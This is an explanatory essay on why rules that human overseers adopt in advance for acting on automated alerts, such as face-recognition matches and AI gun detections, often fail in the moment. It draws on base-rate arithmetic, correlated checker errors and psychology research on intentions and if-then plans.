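# Why rules that human overseers adopt in advance fail when automated alerts arrive

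## Advance commitments, automated alerts and how a rule can fail

People who supervise automated systems often decide in advance how they will treat the systems' warnings. A common rule is that an AI flag is a reason to look further, but an arrest or a shutdown requires other evidence. This rule is easy to agree to in advance but may be harder to keep when a live alert arrives. The news outlet The Banner reported that in October 2025 a school principal in Maryland passed an AI gun alert to police without noticing that trained reviewers had already cancelled it, and officers drew their guns on a student holding a bag of chips.

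Nobody seems to have tested the question directly by asking people to make a pledge and then sending them live AI alerts. The evidence comes instead from related sources, such as research on intentions, experiments with false alarms, and police and hospital records. Each source bears on a slightly different part of the problem, so the parts need names first.

### Who adopts such rules, and why

The clearest examples come from police use of face recognition, software that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a gallery of known faces and returns possible matches. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition* forbids staff to use a match as the sole basis for an arrest. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) requires an investigator to first establish probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest, "with other corroborating evidence". Police in Bristol,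 Virginia, said a match from their new search tool "should be treated like an anonymous tip", according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

The European Union has put versions of the rule into its AI Act. No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the output of a system that identifies people in public places in real time. *Recital 35*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, makes no exception for urgency, although in an emergency police may start a search before requesting authorisation, which they must do within 24 hours. Under *Article 14*, in the same edition, nobody may act on an identification from a high-risk system of this type until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to police and border authorities where it would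 be disproportionate under the law. It takes effect only on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The reasons for such rules are partly legal, since a match alone is not probable cause. Another reason is statistical and applies well beyond policing. A third is psychological, since people tend to rely on an automated cue when they should be looking for themselves.

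### Two kinds of rule and two kinds of error

An overseer is a person with the authority or duty to judge an automated system's output before anyone acts on it. An alert, also called a flag, is a message from the system that something needs attention now. An advance commitment is any rule, pledge or plan that someone adopts before alerts arrive about how to respond to them.

A restraint rule is a commitment not to act until a condition holds, such as "never arrest on a face match alone." The condition is usually corroboration, which means evidence for the alert's content that does not derive from the alert. A response rule is a commitment to act, or at least to check, whenever a given alert arrives, such as "when the gun detector fires, I open the live camera."

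A commission error is acting on an alert that is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with automated decision aids, Skitka includes both following a warning without verifying it and following it despite contrary indications. An omission error is missing a problem because no alert pointed to it, as when a pilot using autopilot fails to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows. Restraint rules are meant to prevent commission errors. A rule triggered by an alert can't prevent omission errors, because they occur when there is no alert.

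Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that the bias produces both kinds of error when the aids are imperfect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, users follow the cue without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway.

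Jovchevski and colleagues count a case as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. Breaking a rule, making an error and showing bias therefore do not always occur together. A detective who arrests the right man on a face match alone has broken the restraint rule but made no commission error. If the detective arrests the wrong man and no contrary evidence was available, that is a commission error but not automation bias in this sense.

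### How often an alert is right

Suppose a threat is present in 1 case in 1,000, and a system raises an alert in 90% of the cases that contain a threat and 1% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 contain a threat, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are right, even though the system's detection and false alarm rates sound good.

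The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, in its odds form:

odds of a threat after the alert = odds before × P(alert | threat) ÷ P(alert | harmless)

The odds before the alert are the ratio of threats to harmless cases, here 1 to 999. P(alert | threat) is the chance of an alert when a threat is present, 0.90, and P(alert | harmless) is the chance of one when there is no threat, 0.01. Their ratio, 90, measures how strong the alert is as evidence of a threat. Multiplying the odds before the alert by 90 gives odds of about 0.09 to 1. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 8%.

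A second check might confirm 90% of real threats and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless cases. If it is independent of the alert, a confirmation multiplies the odds of a real threat by a further 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. This raises them to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. In the 100,000 cases, the check confirms 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 50 of the 999 false ones.

The second check also dismisses nine real threats that the system had found. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on the action being considered. Someone who acts on every alert takes about eleven mistaken actions for each correct one. That may be tolerable if the action is asking people to leave a room, but it is very hard to defend if the action is an arrest at gunpoint. The calculation therefore supports the rule against acting on an alert alone, but only for actions that do serious harm when they are wrong.

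Alerts are unreliable mainly because the threat is rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson also expected that a detector that was mostly wrong would teach the security officer to ignore every alarm, including real ones. A response rule is meant to address that danger, which a restraint rule does nothing to reduce.

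### What makes a second check independent

The rise from 8% to 62% depends on the second check being independent of the alert. This means that, among harmless cases, the check is no more likely to be wrong when the alert is wrong than when the alert is right, and that the same holds among real threats. A check that merely repeats the alert confirms every alert, true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 8%.

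Most real checks fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers are wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and on 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible.

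Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge the same claims and measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in the models' written verdicts. If errors were equally correlated in the threat example, where the error rates are 1% and 5%, the second check would wrongly confirm about 59% of the false alerts, compared with 5% for an independent check. A confirmed alert would then be right about 12% of the time, so the second check would lose nearly all of its benefit.

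An overseer who asks a second AI model may get the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, where chance would give a third. More accurate models had more correlated errors. The overlap was greater on questions of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a model from another developer's family lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. These studies tested language models on set questions, so their figures should not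 be applied to a gun detector or a face search. They are still a reason not to assume that two systems are independent because they have different names.

Human reviewers can also fail to be independent of one another. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) requires an examiner to "corroborate" a possible match with at least one other examiner and a supervisor. This can catch one examiner's lapse, but if they all compare the same photographs, it does little to prevent a false match between two people who look alike. The department separately requires other kinds of evidence before an arrest, such as phone data, DNA or eyewitness testimony.

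Eyewitness testimony is the questionable item on that list. Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", and the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, argued in a letter on the state's model policy that a photo lineup cannot meet this requirement. The software selected the suspect because they resembled the person in the image, and a witness who picks the same face may be responding to the same resemblance.

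### How firmly a commitment binds

Advance commitments differ in what it costs to break them. From the loosest to the tightest:

1. A private intention. Nobody else knows of it, and the overseer can drop it for free.
2. An if-then plan, which ties one response to one cue ("if a match comes in, I will ask for the phone records"). Psychologists call it an implementation intention. Dropping it is free as well, but the cue is supposed to bring the response to mind.
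3. A public pledge. Colleagues can notice a breach and think less of the person.
4. A written policy with sanctions. The Detroit Police Department classes any violation of its face-recognition directive as major misconduct, for which the remedy is dismissal.
5. A technical block, such as software that will not send a warrant request until a second officer has entered an approval. This is one form of binding safeguard, an arrangement that makes the forbidden action impossible, or ineffective, until a condition holds.

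The order reflects how serious the consequences of breaking each kind of commitment are. How often people keep each kind has to be measured, and that order may differ, because a simple plan may come to mind more readily than subsection 5.2 of an eight-page directive.

The steps also overlap in practice. A Detroit investigator needs written approval from two commanding officers before an arrest that follows from a face match, but one who skips the request can still make the arrest. For warrants, the rule would become a binding safeguard if prosecutors sent back every request that lacked the approvals.

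Another weakness of policies is that the person on duty may never have committed to them. In Detroit, an assistant chief proposed the 2023 revisions after consulting a captain and the director of crime data, and the directive then went to the chief for signature. A detective on a night shift two years later may have had no part in this, and may have read the document once or not at all. If that detective arrests someone on a match alone, the department's rule has failed, but this does not show that the detective broke a promise under pressure, because the detective may never have made one.

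### Four ways a rule fails

When an alert arrives and someone acts against the rule, one of four things has usually happened:

- The rule does not come to mind. The overseer sees the alert and acts, and remembers the rule afterwards or never.
- The rule comes to mind, but the overseer wrongly judges it satisfied, for example by counting a photo lineup, or a second model's agreement, as corroboration.
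- The overseer knowingly sets the rule aside, perhaps because the threat looks too grave to wait.
- Someone outside the rule acts. In Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the power to validate or cancel a gun alert belongs to trained safety staff, and others receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", the principal included.

These failures need different remedies. An on-screen reminder can help an overseer who would otherwise forget the rule, but not one who sincerely believes that a lineup counts as corroboration. That overseer needs a stricter definition of corroboration. Sanctions mainly affect people who are considering breaking the rule. For outsiders, the obvious remedy is to send the alert to fewer people. A technical block can stop violations caused by either forgetting or defiance, but only if it tests for the right thing. For example,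 a warrant form that accepts "eyewitness identification" as the second piece of evidence will not prevent the lineup mistake.

Records rarely show which of the four occurred. An arrest file that contains only a face match could come from an officer who forgot the rule or from one who ignored it, and an officer facing dismissal has a motive to claim to have forgotten. Experiments can do more to separate the explanations. Skitka ran scenario studies that made the automated and the other information equally conspicuous, to learn whether people fail to look for contrary evidence or see it and discount it. But these studies test how people handle evidence, and a participant who reads the contrary gauge and follows the computer anyway shows strong automation bias but may never have committed to doing otherwise.

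## How often intentions turn into action

An overseer who agrees to corroborate every alert before acting has formed an intention. For about fifty years, psychologists have measured how often people carry out their intentions, and they call the shortfall the intention-behavior gap. A typical study asks people whether they intend to do something, such as exercise or attend a cancer screening, and checks some weeks later whether they did it.

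### How well intentions predict behavior

The best-known figure comes from the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, who in 2002 pooled the results of 422 studies with 82,107 participants. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behavior. Variance measures how much people differ from one another, here in how much they exercise or how reliably they use condoms. If intentions accounted for all of it, you could predict exactly what a person would do from their intention. The 28% is the square of the correlation between intentions and behavior, which is 0.53. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.5 large.

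Sheeran sorted participants in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening by whether they had intended to act and whether they then acted. The median share of intenders who did not act was 47%, so people acted on their intentions about half the time, not 28% of the time. Among people who did not intend to act, the median share who acted anyway was only 7%.

Newer syntheses find a somewhat weaker link between intentions and behavior. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined meta-analyses covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42, so intentions accounted for about 18% of the variance in behavior. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies.

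Even this weaker link exists partly because people keep doing what they already do. Someone who already jogs intends to jog and will probably go on jogging. In the 239 studies that took past behavior into account, Conner and Norman found that the correlation between intention and later behavior fell to 0.22. That figure is the better guide for an overseer adopting a new rule, though it may be a little low. Researchers usually measure past and future behavior with the same questions, which makes the two look more alike and leaves less for intention to explain.

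### What happens when an experiment changes the intention

A correlation can't show that intentions cause behavior. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which chance decided who received a treatment that strengthened their intentions, such as a persuasive message, and who did not. The treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36. The statistic d expresses the difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread among people:

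d = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means the average treated person scores higher than 64% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So if half of the comparison group followed a rule, roughly 64% of the treated group would follow it.

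Changes in intention may not account for all of that improvement. Conner and Norman point to 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) but behavior still changed by 0.20, so something else, perhaps greater confidence, must have contributed. Still, the experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more, as one would expect if intentions matter. Later reviews of narrower topics differ on how much they matter. In 11 exercise experiments, intentions changed by 0.45 and behavior by only 0.15, while in 25 experiments on exercise and diet, intentions changed by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41.

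When a police department trains its detectives and then surveys them, it measures how much their intentions have changed. Their sincere agreement that a face match is only a lead is encouraging, but their behavior will probably change less than their intentions did.

### What widens or narrows the gap

How well an intention predicts behavior depends most consistently on its stability, meaning whether it is still the same when the time comes to act. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation with behavior was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) reports that stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests. Strong intentions, which people hold with certainty and consider important, also predict behavior better, but apparently because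 they last and take priority over other goals. *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?* reports that this advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for stability and competing goals. A signature on an annual policy form records what the signer intended that day, and nobody knows whether they still intend it months later.

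Competing goals explain many of the failures. Prestwich and colleagues describe a study in which 45% of people who had not exercised as they intended said they were too busy. In another, people did not use a condom as they had intended because having sex mattered more to them at that moment than avoiding infection. Overseers can face the same conflict. Someone may want both to protect pupils and to avoid false accusations, and see no conflict between these goals until a gun alert arrives and one seems far more urgent.

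Habit can override an intention without the person noticing any conflict. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, argue that people automatically carry out actions they have practised often in a constant setting. Conscious intentions matter more when the action is unfamiliar or the setting keeps changing. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe a curve on which some experience makes intentions more stable and so more predictive, but a great deal of experience turns the behavior into a habit that intentions predict less well. An overseer who clears forty alerts a shift on the same screen is probably well along that curve. A new rule to open the live camera would then have to displace any habit of clicking "confirm", though it would be easier to keep if the overseer already opened the camera out of habit.

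### Forgetting within seconds

People also forget their intentions. Among women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so, 70% gave forgetting as the reason, according to Prestwich and colleagues, though people may find "I forgot" an easy excuse. That forgetting happened over weeks, but people can forget an intention much faster.

In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2003) had 40 people work through short computer tasks, such as sums and trivia questions, that changed every minute. Whenever the screen turned red, participants had to wait until the current task ended, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later, and then press a certain key. People who only had to work on the current task while they waited remembered about 92% of the time. People who also had to listen to a stream of digits and count pairs of odd ones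 remembered 76% of the time. The length of the wait made no difference. A 15-second interruption had a larger effect, reducing success from 90% to 58% among people who did not have to monitor digits.

Afterwards, every participant could still state what the red screen required, but the rule had not come to mind when they needed it. This is the first of the four failures described earlier, reproduced in a laboratory on roughly the timescale of an alert. In two further experiments, neither rehearsing the intention nor forming an if-then plan reduced the forgetting.

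An overseer who must wait for corroboration is in a similar position. The alert arrives, the rule requires a pause, and during the pause the phone rings and a second alert appears. The stakes are higher than in a psychology experiment, where forgetting to press a key harms nobody. An overseer might therefore hold to the rule more firmly, or might be too absorbed in the threat to think of it. Dismukes (2012), in *Prospective Memory in Workplace and Everyday Situations*, notes that such lapses can be fatal and that little memory research has addressed workplace situations.

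### Misjudging how one will feel

People who are calm or well fed, and so in a "cold" state, commonly underestimate how strongly fear, hunger or arousal will affect their choices later. The economist George Loewenstein called this error the "hot-cold empathy gap". Sheeran and Webb connect it to the intention-behavior gap in two ways. People in a cold state set goals that are too optimistic because they don't account for their later feelings. Then, when the time comes to act, they have second thoughts and revise the goal.

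People seem likely to underestimate how they will feel when a gun alert arrives, because they write policies at their desks and receive the alerts in a fright. But the research that Sheeran and Webb draw on concerns bodily drives such as hunger and arousal. An overseer facing a possible gunman is more likely to feel fear for other people and fear of blame. It is a guess that people underestimate those feelings as much.

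Rhodes and colleagues found that people who expect to regret not exercising are more likely to follow through on their intention to exercise. An overseer can expect to regret arresting an innocent man, which supports a rule of restraint, but can also expect to regret ignoring a real gun. The second regret may well be more vivid while the alert is on the screen.

### A plan that meets a live stream of events

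Most of this research measures intention and behavior only once each. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) followed people's plans for when to stop a losing gamble while the gamble was still unfolding.

One study used records from an online brokerage with 187,521 traders. When opening a position, each trader had to name the loss and the gain at which they would get out, and could change both limits afterwards. The most common plan was to get out after a small loss but hold on for a larger gain. But when a position lost money, the traders' most common response was to push the loss limit further away. When it made money, they tended to sell by hand before it reached the gain limit. The median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, counting borrowed money, and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger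 than its gain limit. Some changes may have been sensible reactions to news, and traders left the limits alone on 46% of positions.

To rule out new information as an explanation, the researchers ran experiments with a gamble that taught participants nothing new as they played. In each of up to 26 rounds, participants could stake 50 cents on a fair bet that either doubled the money or lost it. One group of 99 people set binding limits in advance, and 85% of them planned to stop sooner when losing than when winning. On average, they chose to stop after losing $4.06 or winning $7.88. Another 99 people decided round by round, but they were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

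This comparison can't show people breaking their own plans, because the planners and the deciders were different people. A further experiment could, because its 149 participants each set their own limits. They were then randomly assigned to have those limits be binding or non-binding. Among those with non-binding limits who reached one, 80.7% took on more risk. Yet people with non-binding limits had been about as willing to start gambling as people with binding ones, which the researchers call an "illusion of commitment".

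Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with prospect theory, a model of choice in which people give too much weight to small chances and take more risks when they are behind. Before the first bet, people are attracted to a plan with small losses and a small chance of a big win. After a run of losses, that chance has mostly gone, and they mainly want to get back to even. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since the participants had set the limits themselves shortly before.

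An overseer isn't trying to win back money, so this mechanism may not apply to alerts. The 80.7% comes from only part of a group of 149, and breaking the limit lost people no money on average because the bet was fair. The misplaced confidence seems more likely to carry over to overseers. A school or police force may accept a detector with many false alarms because it has a rule against acting on an alert alone. If overseers can override that rule whenever they like, it offers little protection from the false alarms the institution has accepted.

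### From health habits to alerts

Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the cross‐section* that figures like Sheeran's 47% compare different people and can't describe how one person behaves from day to day. They cite a study in which about half of the variation in intentions to exercise, and over three-quarters of the variation in daily exercise, occurred within individuals. The 47% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that an overseer will break a rule at the next alert. Suppose a department's overseers break a rule on 47% of alerts. If certain people never follow the rule, the department can retrain them, but if everyone lapses on busy nights, retraining a few people will do little.

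The health studies also cover a much longer period than an overseer has to respond to an alert. An overseer may adopt a rule in January, receive an alert in June and have ten seconds to respond. Findings about stability and habit probably carry over fairly well to the months between January and June, when an intention can fade or a routine can replace it. The memory experiment is the closest evidence for the ten seconds. Its main result was that people fail to keep an intention in mind when their attention is divided, which plausibly applies to any busy control room.

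Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention usually had larger effects on objective measures of behavior than on self-reports. So although people misreport how much they exercise, relying on self-reports is a less serious problem than one might expect.

Whether the findings apply also depends on the kind of rule. A response rule, such as opening the live camera at every gun alert, resembles an intention to exercise, because a person can fail at either by doing nothing. A restraint rule, which tells the overseer not to act, is less like the behaviors studied. The low rate at which non-intenders acted anyway (7%) may not apply to it, because most of them had nothing pushing them to exercise or attend a screening, while an alert pushes the overseer to act. Conner and Norman report that changes in intention had less effect on risky behaviors, which are often reactions to company and circumstances,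 than on healthy ones. Changes in attitude likewise did more to make people start or increase a behavior than to make them reduce one. If reactions to alerts are similar, a restraint rule may be harder to keep than a response rule.

The participants in these studies reported their own intentions, whereas many overseers work under a rule that someone else wrote. Sheeran and Webb cite evidence that intentions predict behavior better when they rest on a person's own beliefs about the outcome than when they rest on social pressure. That suggests a detective who believes that face matches are often wrong will drop a policy less readily than one who follows it only because colleagues expect it. A detective with no personal commitment to the rule may still keep it to avoid dismissal, but studies of health habits offer almost no evidence about how often that works, because people don't lose their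 jobs for skipping the gym.

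## Experiments on if-then plans

An overseer who has resolved to be careful with AI flags must still recognize, when one arrives, that the resolution applies, and then decide what being careful requires. An if-then plan settles both in advance by tying a response to a cue. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed such plans in 1993 as a way to narrow the intention-behavior gap. Researchers have since run hundreds of tests, many comparing people who make a plan with people who only have the goal.

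### From cue to response

Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, attribute the effect to two processes, one for each half of the plan.

The "if" part of a plan makes the cue easier to notice. In one experiment, people had the goal of redeeming a coupon while walking through a cafeteria to the exit, a routine that takes almost no attention. Half of them turned the details into an if-then plan. In a word test before the walk, the planners recognized words connected with the expected cue faster than the others did, and more of them later redeemed the coupon. Their faster recognition partly explained their higher redemption rate.

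The "then" half links the response to the cue, so the response starts quickly and without a fresh decision. In another experiment, people sorted shapes into round and angular ones, and some had planned to press the button especially fast if they saw a triangle. The experimenters sometimes flashed a triangle too briefly for anyone to be aware of it. After these flashes, the planners classified angular shapes faster, while people who had only the goal did not.

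A general resolution such as "I'll be careful" specifies neither when to act nor what to do. The overseer has to recognize the occasion unaided and then think of a response with the alert already on the screen. An if-then plan therefore mainly helps an overseer who would otherwise forget the rule. It can also help one who misjudges what counts as corroboration, but only if the response written into the plan does count.

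If-then plans do little for people who don't care about the goal. In a study that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer cite, having a plan greatly helped people with a strong goal but not those with a weak goal. A department that gives every detective the same if-then plan can't expect it to do much for detectives who consider the underlying rule a nuisance.

### How large the effect is

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, provides the best-known estimate of how much if-then plans help. Across 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants, making such a plan improved goal achievement by d = 0.65 compared with having the goal alone. If half of the people with only a goal achieved it, an effect of this size would mean that roughly 74% of planners did.

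A later and much larger synthesis of 642 tests, which Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published online in 2024, found a smaller effect. The average effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions* gives an overall average of 0.36 and an average of 0.27 for behavior change, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 61%.

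Even these averages may be too high, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. A correction called trim-and-fill, which infers the missing studies from how lopsided the published results are, hardly changed the overall figure (0.35). Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over several models of how the bias might work, cut it to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. An effect of 0.15 would raise 50% to only 56%. Both corrections apply to all outcomes together, so the corrected figure for behavior alone could be lower still. An institution deciding how much safety to expect from a plan should probably count on only the low figure.

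Field trials show a similar spread. In a study of 114 women at a rural English medical practice, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended it, compared with 69% of the others. These women were already highly motivated. In a study of 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked some of them when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among people who got no call. Many people assigned to the calls never answered the phone. Among those reached, the estimated gain was 4.1 percentage points, though part of that may have come from the reminder rather than the plan.

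Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer also found larger effects when plans had an explicit if-then format, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan. Most of these comparisons are between different studies, which may also differ in other ways. But they suggest that a plan may help overseers more if they practice it at the console than if they only read it in a slide deck.

### Plans under mental load

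Control rooms are busy, so a plan that needed spare attention would be of little use there. Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) tested whether if-then plans need it by giving people two tasks at once. In one experiment, 68 students worked on nonsense syllables in one window of a screen, either saying whatever came to mind or repeating the syllables aloud and memorizing them. Numbers and letters appeared in a second window, and the students had to press a button only for numbers. Half the students formed a plan to respond particularly fast to the number 5. The other half wrote the number down 25 times, which made it just as familiar without creating a plan.

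The planners responded to the number 5 about 34 milliseconds faster than to other numbers, while the writers responded to it only 5 milliseconds faster. Memorizing syllables did not significantly reduce the planners' advantage.

A second experiment was closer to monitoring work. Thirty-three students used a mouse to keep a square around a circle that wandered across the screen, while numbers and letters appeared inside the circle. Each student did the task once with a plan for the number 3 and once after only becoming familiar with the number. The speed-up was 83 milliseconds with a plan and 62 without. Brandstätter and colleagues then made the square smaller, which cut the average overlap between square and circle from 97% to 82%. With a plan, the speed-up fell from 90 to 80 milliseconds, a difference that chance could easily explain, and planning did not make the tracking worse.

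With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of planning's advantage when the tracking was hard. It also measured only how quickly people pressed a key that they were all going to press anyway, and the differences were fractions of a second. Planning kept its relative advantage when the tracking was hard, but students still responded to the planned number more slowly than when the tracking was easy.

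These results seem to conflict with the memory experiments of Einstein and colleagues, in which if-then plans did not reduce forgetting. A likely reason is that the button-pressers responded as soon as they saw the cue, whereas Einstein's participants had to wait. If that is right, a plan works best when the overseer can act at once, and worst when it requires waiting. "If a match comes in, I will hold off until I hear from the lab" has the form of an if-then plan, but it requires the kind of open-ended wait during which people forget.

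### Plans under a deadline

Mendoza, Gollwitzer and Amodio (2010), in *Reducing the Expression of Implicit Stereotypes*, tested if-then plans in a simulated shooting task. Students, none of whom were Black, saw pictures of Black and White men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. They had to press "Shoot" if the man held a gun and "Don't Shoot" if he didn't, within 630 milliseconds, which was too fast for deliberation. People doing this task typically shoot unarmed Black men by mistake more often than unarmed White men.

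In the first experiment, some of the students rehearsed a plan: "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race!" Across the 68 students in the analysis, errors averaged 13% with the plan and 17% without it. The error rate for unarmed Black men was 12% with the plan and 22% without it, and for unarmed White men it was 12% with the plan and 17% without it. The planners did not respond more slowly. They were also not reliably worse at shooting armed men, so they weren't simply pressing "Don't Shoot" more often.

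Mendoza and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to work out what had changed. It compares pictures in which the stereotype points to the right answer (an armed Black man) with pictures in which it points to the wrong one (an unarmed Black man):

C = P(correct | stereotype points the right way) − P(stereotyped error | stereotype points the wrong way)

A = P(stereotyped error | stereotype points the wrong way) ÷ (1 − C)

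C estimates how often a person responds to the object itself, and A estimates how often the person follows the stereotype when they don't. Without a plan, students responded correctly to 87% of armed Black men and wrongly shot 22% of unarmed ones, so C was 0.87 − 0.22 = 0.65. With the plan, C rose to 0.77 and A, averaged across students, fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so the plan both increased attention to the object and reduced the stereotype's influence.

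The students without a plan had received no extra advice, so perhaps any advice would have helped. A second experiment, with 88 students in the analysis, therefore added a group that adopted the same rule as a plain goal. These students told themselves they would always shoot a person with a gun and never shoot a person with an object, while the planners' statements began "If I see a person with a gun" and "If I see a person with an object". Planners made errors on 11% of trials, compared with 15% for the other two groups combined. Students with the plain goal did not do reliably better than students with no strategy.

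That result is weaker evidence than it seems that the if-then wording matters. The plain-goal group's average error rate across the four kinds of picture was between 13% and 14%, not far above the planners' 11%. On individual kinds of picture, the planners did reliably better only on armed Black men. The part of the plan most like a restraint rule, "then I will not shoot", went with a drop in mistaken shootings that was small enough to be chance.

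Stewart and Payne (2008), in *Bringing automatic stereotyping under control*, had people plan to think a specific counterstereotypical thought, such as "safe", whenever they saw a Black face. In three experiments, the plan reduced automatic stereotyping. It took little practice and carried over to faces the participants had not seen before. It changed the estimate of automatic bias (A) but not the estimate of control (C). General goals have a worse record on tasks of this kind, and they backfired in *Best laid plans*, the weapon-identification study by Payne, Lambert and Jacoby.

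An overseer who has to judge whether an object in a camera image is a gun faces something like the shooting task, and a plan might make that judgment a few percentage points more accurate. But the students had all the evidence they needed in front of them, while a detective with a face match has to go and find more, which can't be done in 630 milliseconds.

### Planning to stop and think

An if-then plan can also tie a cue to deliberation, because only the start of the response needs to be automatic. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) found that people who had made an if-then plan to deliberate adjusted their decisions more when new information became available. Adjusting a decision is closer to what a restraint rule requires than pressing a button fast. An overseer who has half decided that an alert is real, and then learns that a reviewer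 has cancelled it, needs to reopen the decision.

Groups can also use if-then plans. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, studied decisions in which each member of a group knows something the others don't, so the best option becomes clear only when they pool what they know. Groups that had made an if-then plan to review their information made better decisions. Two officers who must both approve an arrest could be in this position if one knows that the match came from a blurred image and the other knows that the suspect was at work that day.

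Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, now list decision making among the kinds of performance that if-then plans can improve, alongside attention control and remembering to act. A plan to deliberate seems well suited to a face match, where the detective has hours or days. It is less clear that anyone would have time to deliberate after a gun alert, or would accept the delay.

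### Missed cues and faulty plans

Plans work partly by making their cues prominent, but this can also make people miss other cues. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer report an experiment in which people listened to a story and tried to catch every five-letter word. Some formed plans for two of the words, "Laura" and "mouse", which made up half of the five-letter words in the story. The planners caught those two more often than people without plans did, but they caught fewer of the others. An overseer with a well-rehearsed plan for gun alerts might likewise be slower to notice a teacher's radio call about a fight, which would be an omission error.

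Planners can also be slow to abandon a bad plan. In another experiment, people looked for the shortest way through mazes after hearing that a green arrow would mark shortcuts. Some planned to press a button quickly whenever the arrow appeared. The arrow was right only 30% of the time, yet the planners were more reluctant to give up on it than people who had only the goal of finding the shortest route. The reluctance disappeared when the experimenter told participants that they were failing.

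None of these experiments used a real automated warning system. The maze experiment comes closest, because its arrow was an unreliable signal from a machine and participants had to discover this for themselves. It suggests that an institution should choose the action in the "then" half carefully. The plan "If the gun alert sounds, then I will lock down the school" would be hard to abandon even if nine in ten alerts were false. If the plan is instead "then I will open the live camera", the same persistence is useful. Axelsson worried that security officers would learn to ignore a detector that was mostly wrong, and an overseer who keeps checking automatically is protected from that. Telling overseers after each alert whether it was real would help them drop a bad plan, but it might also weaken a good one.

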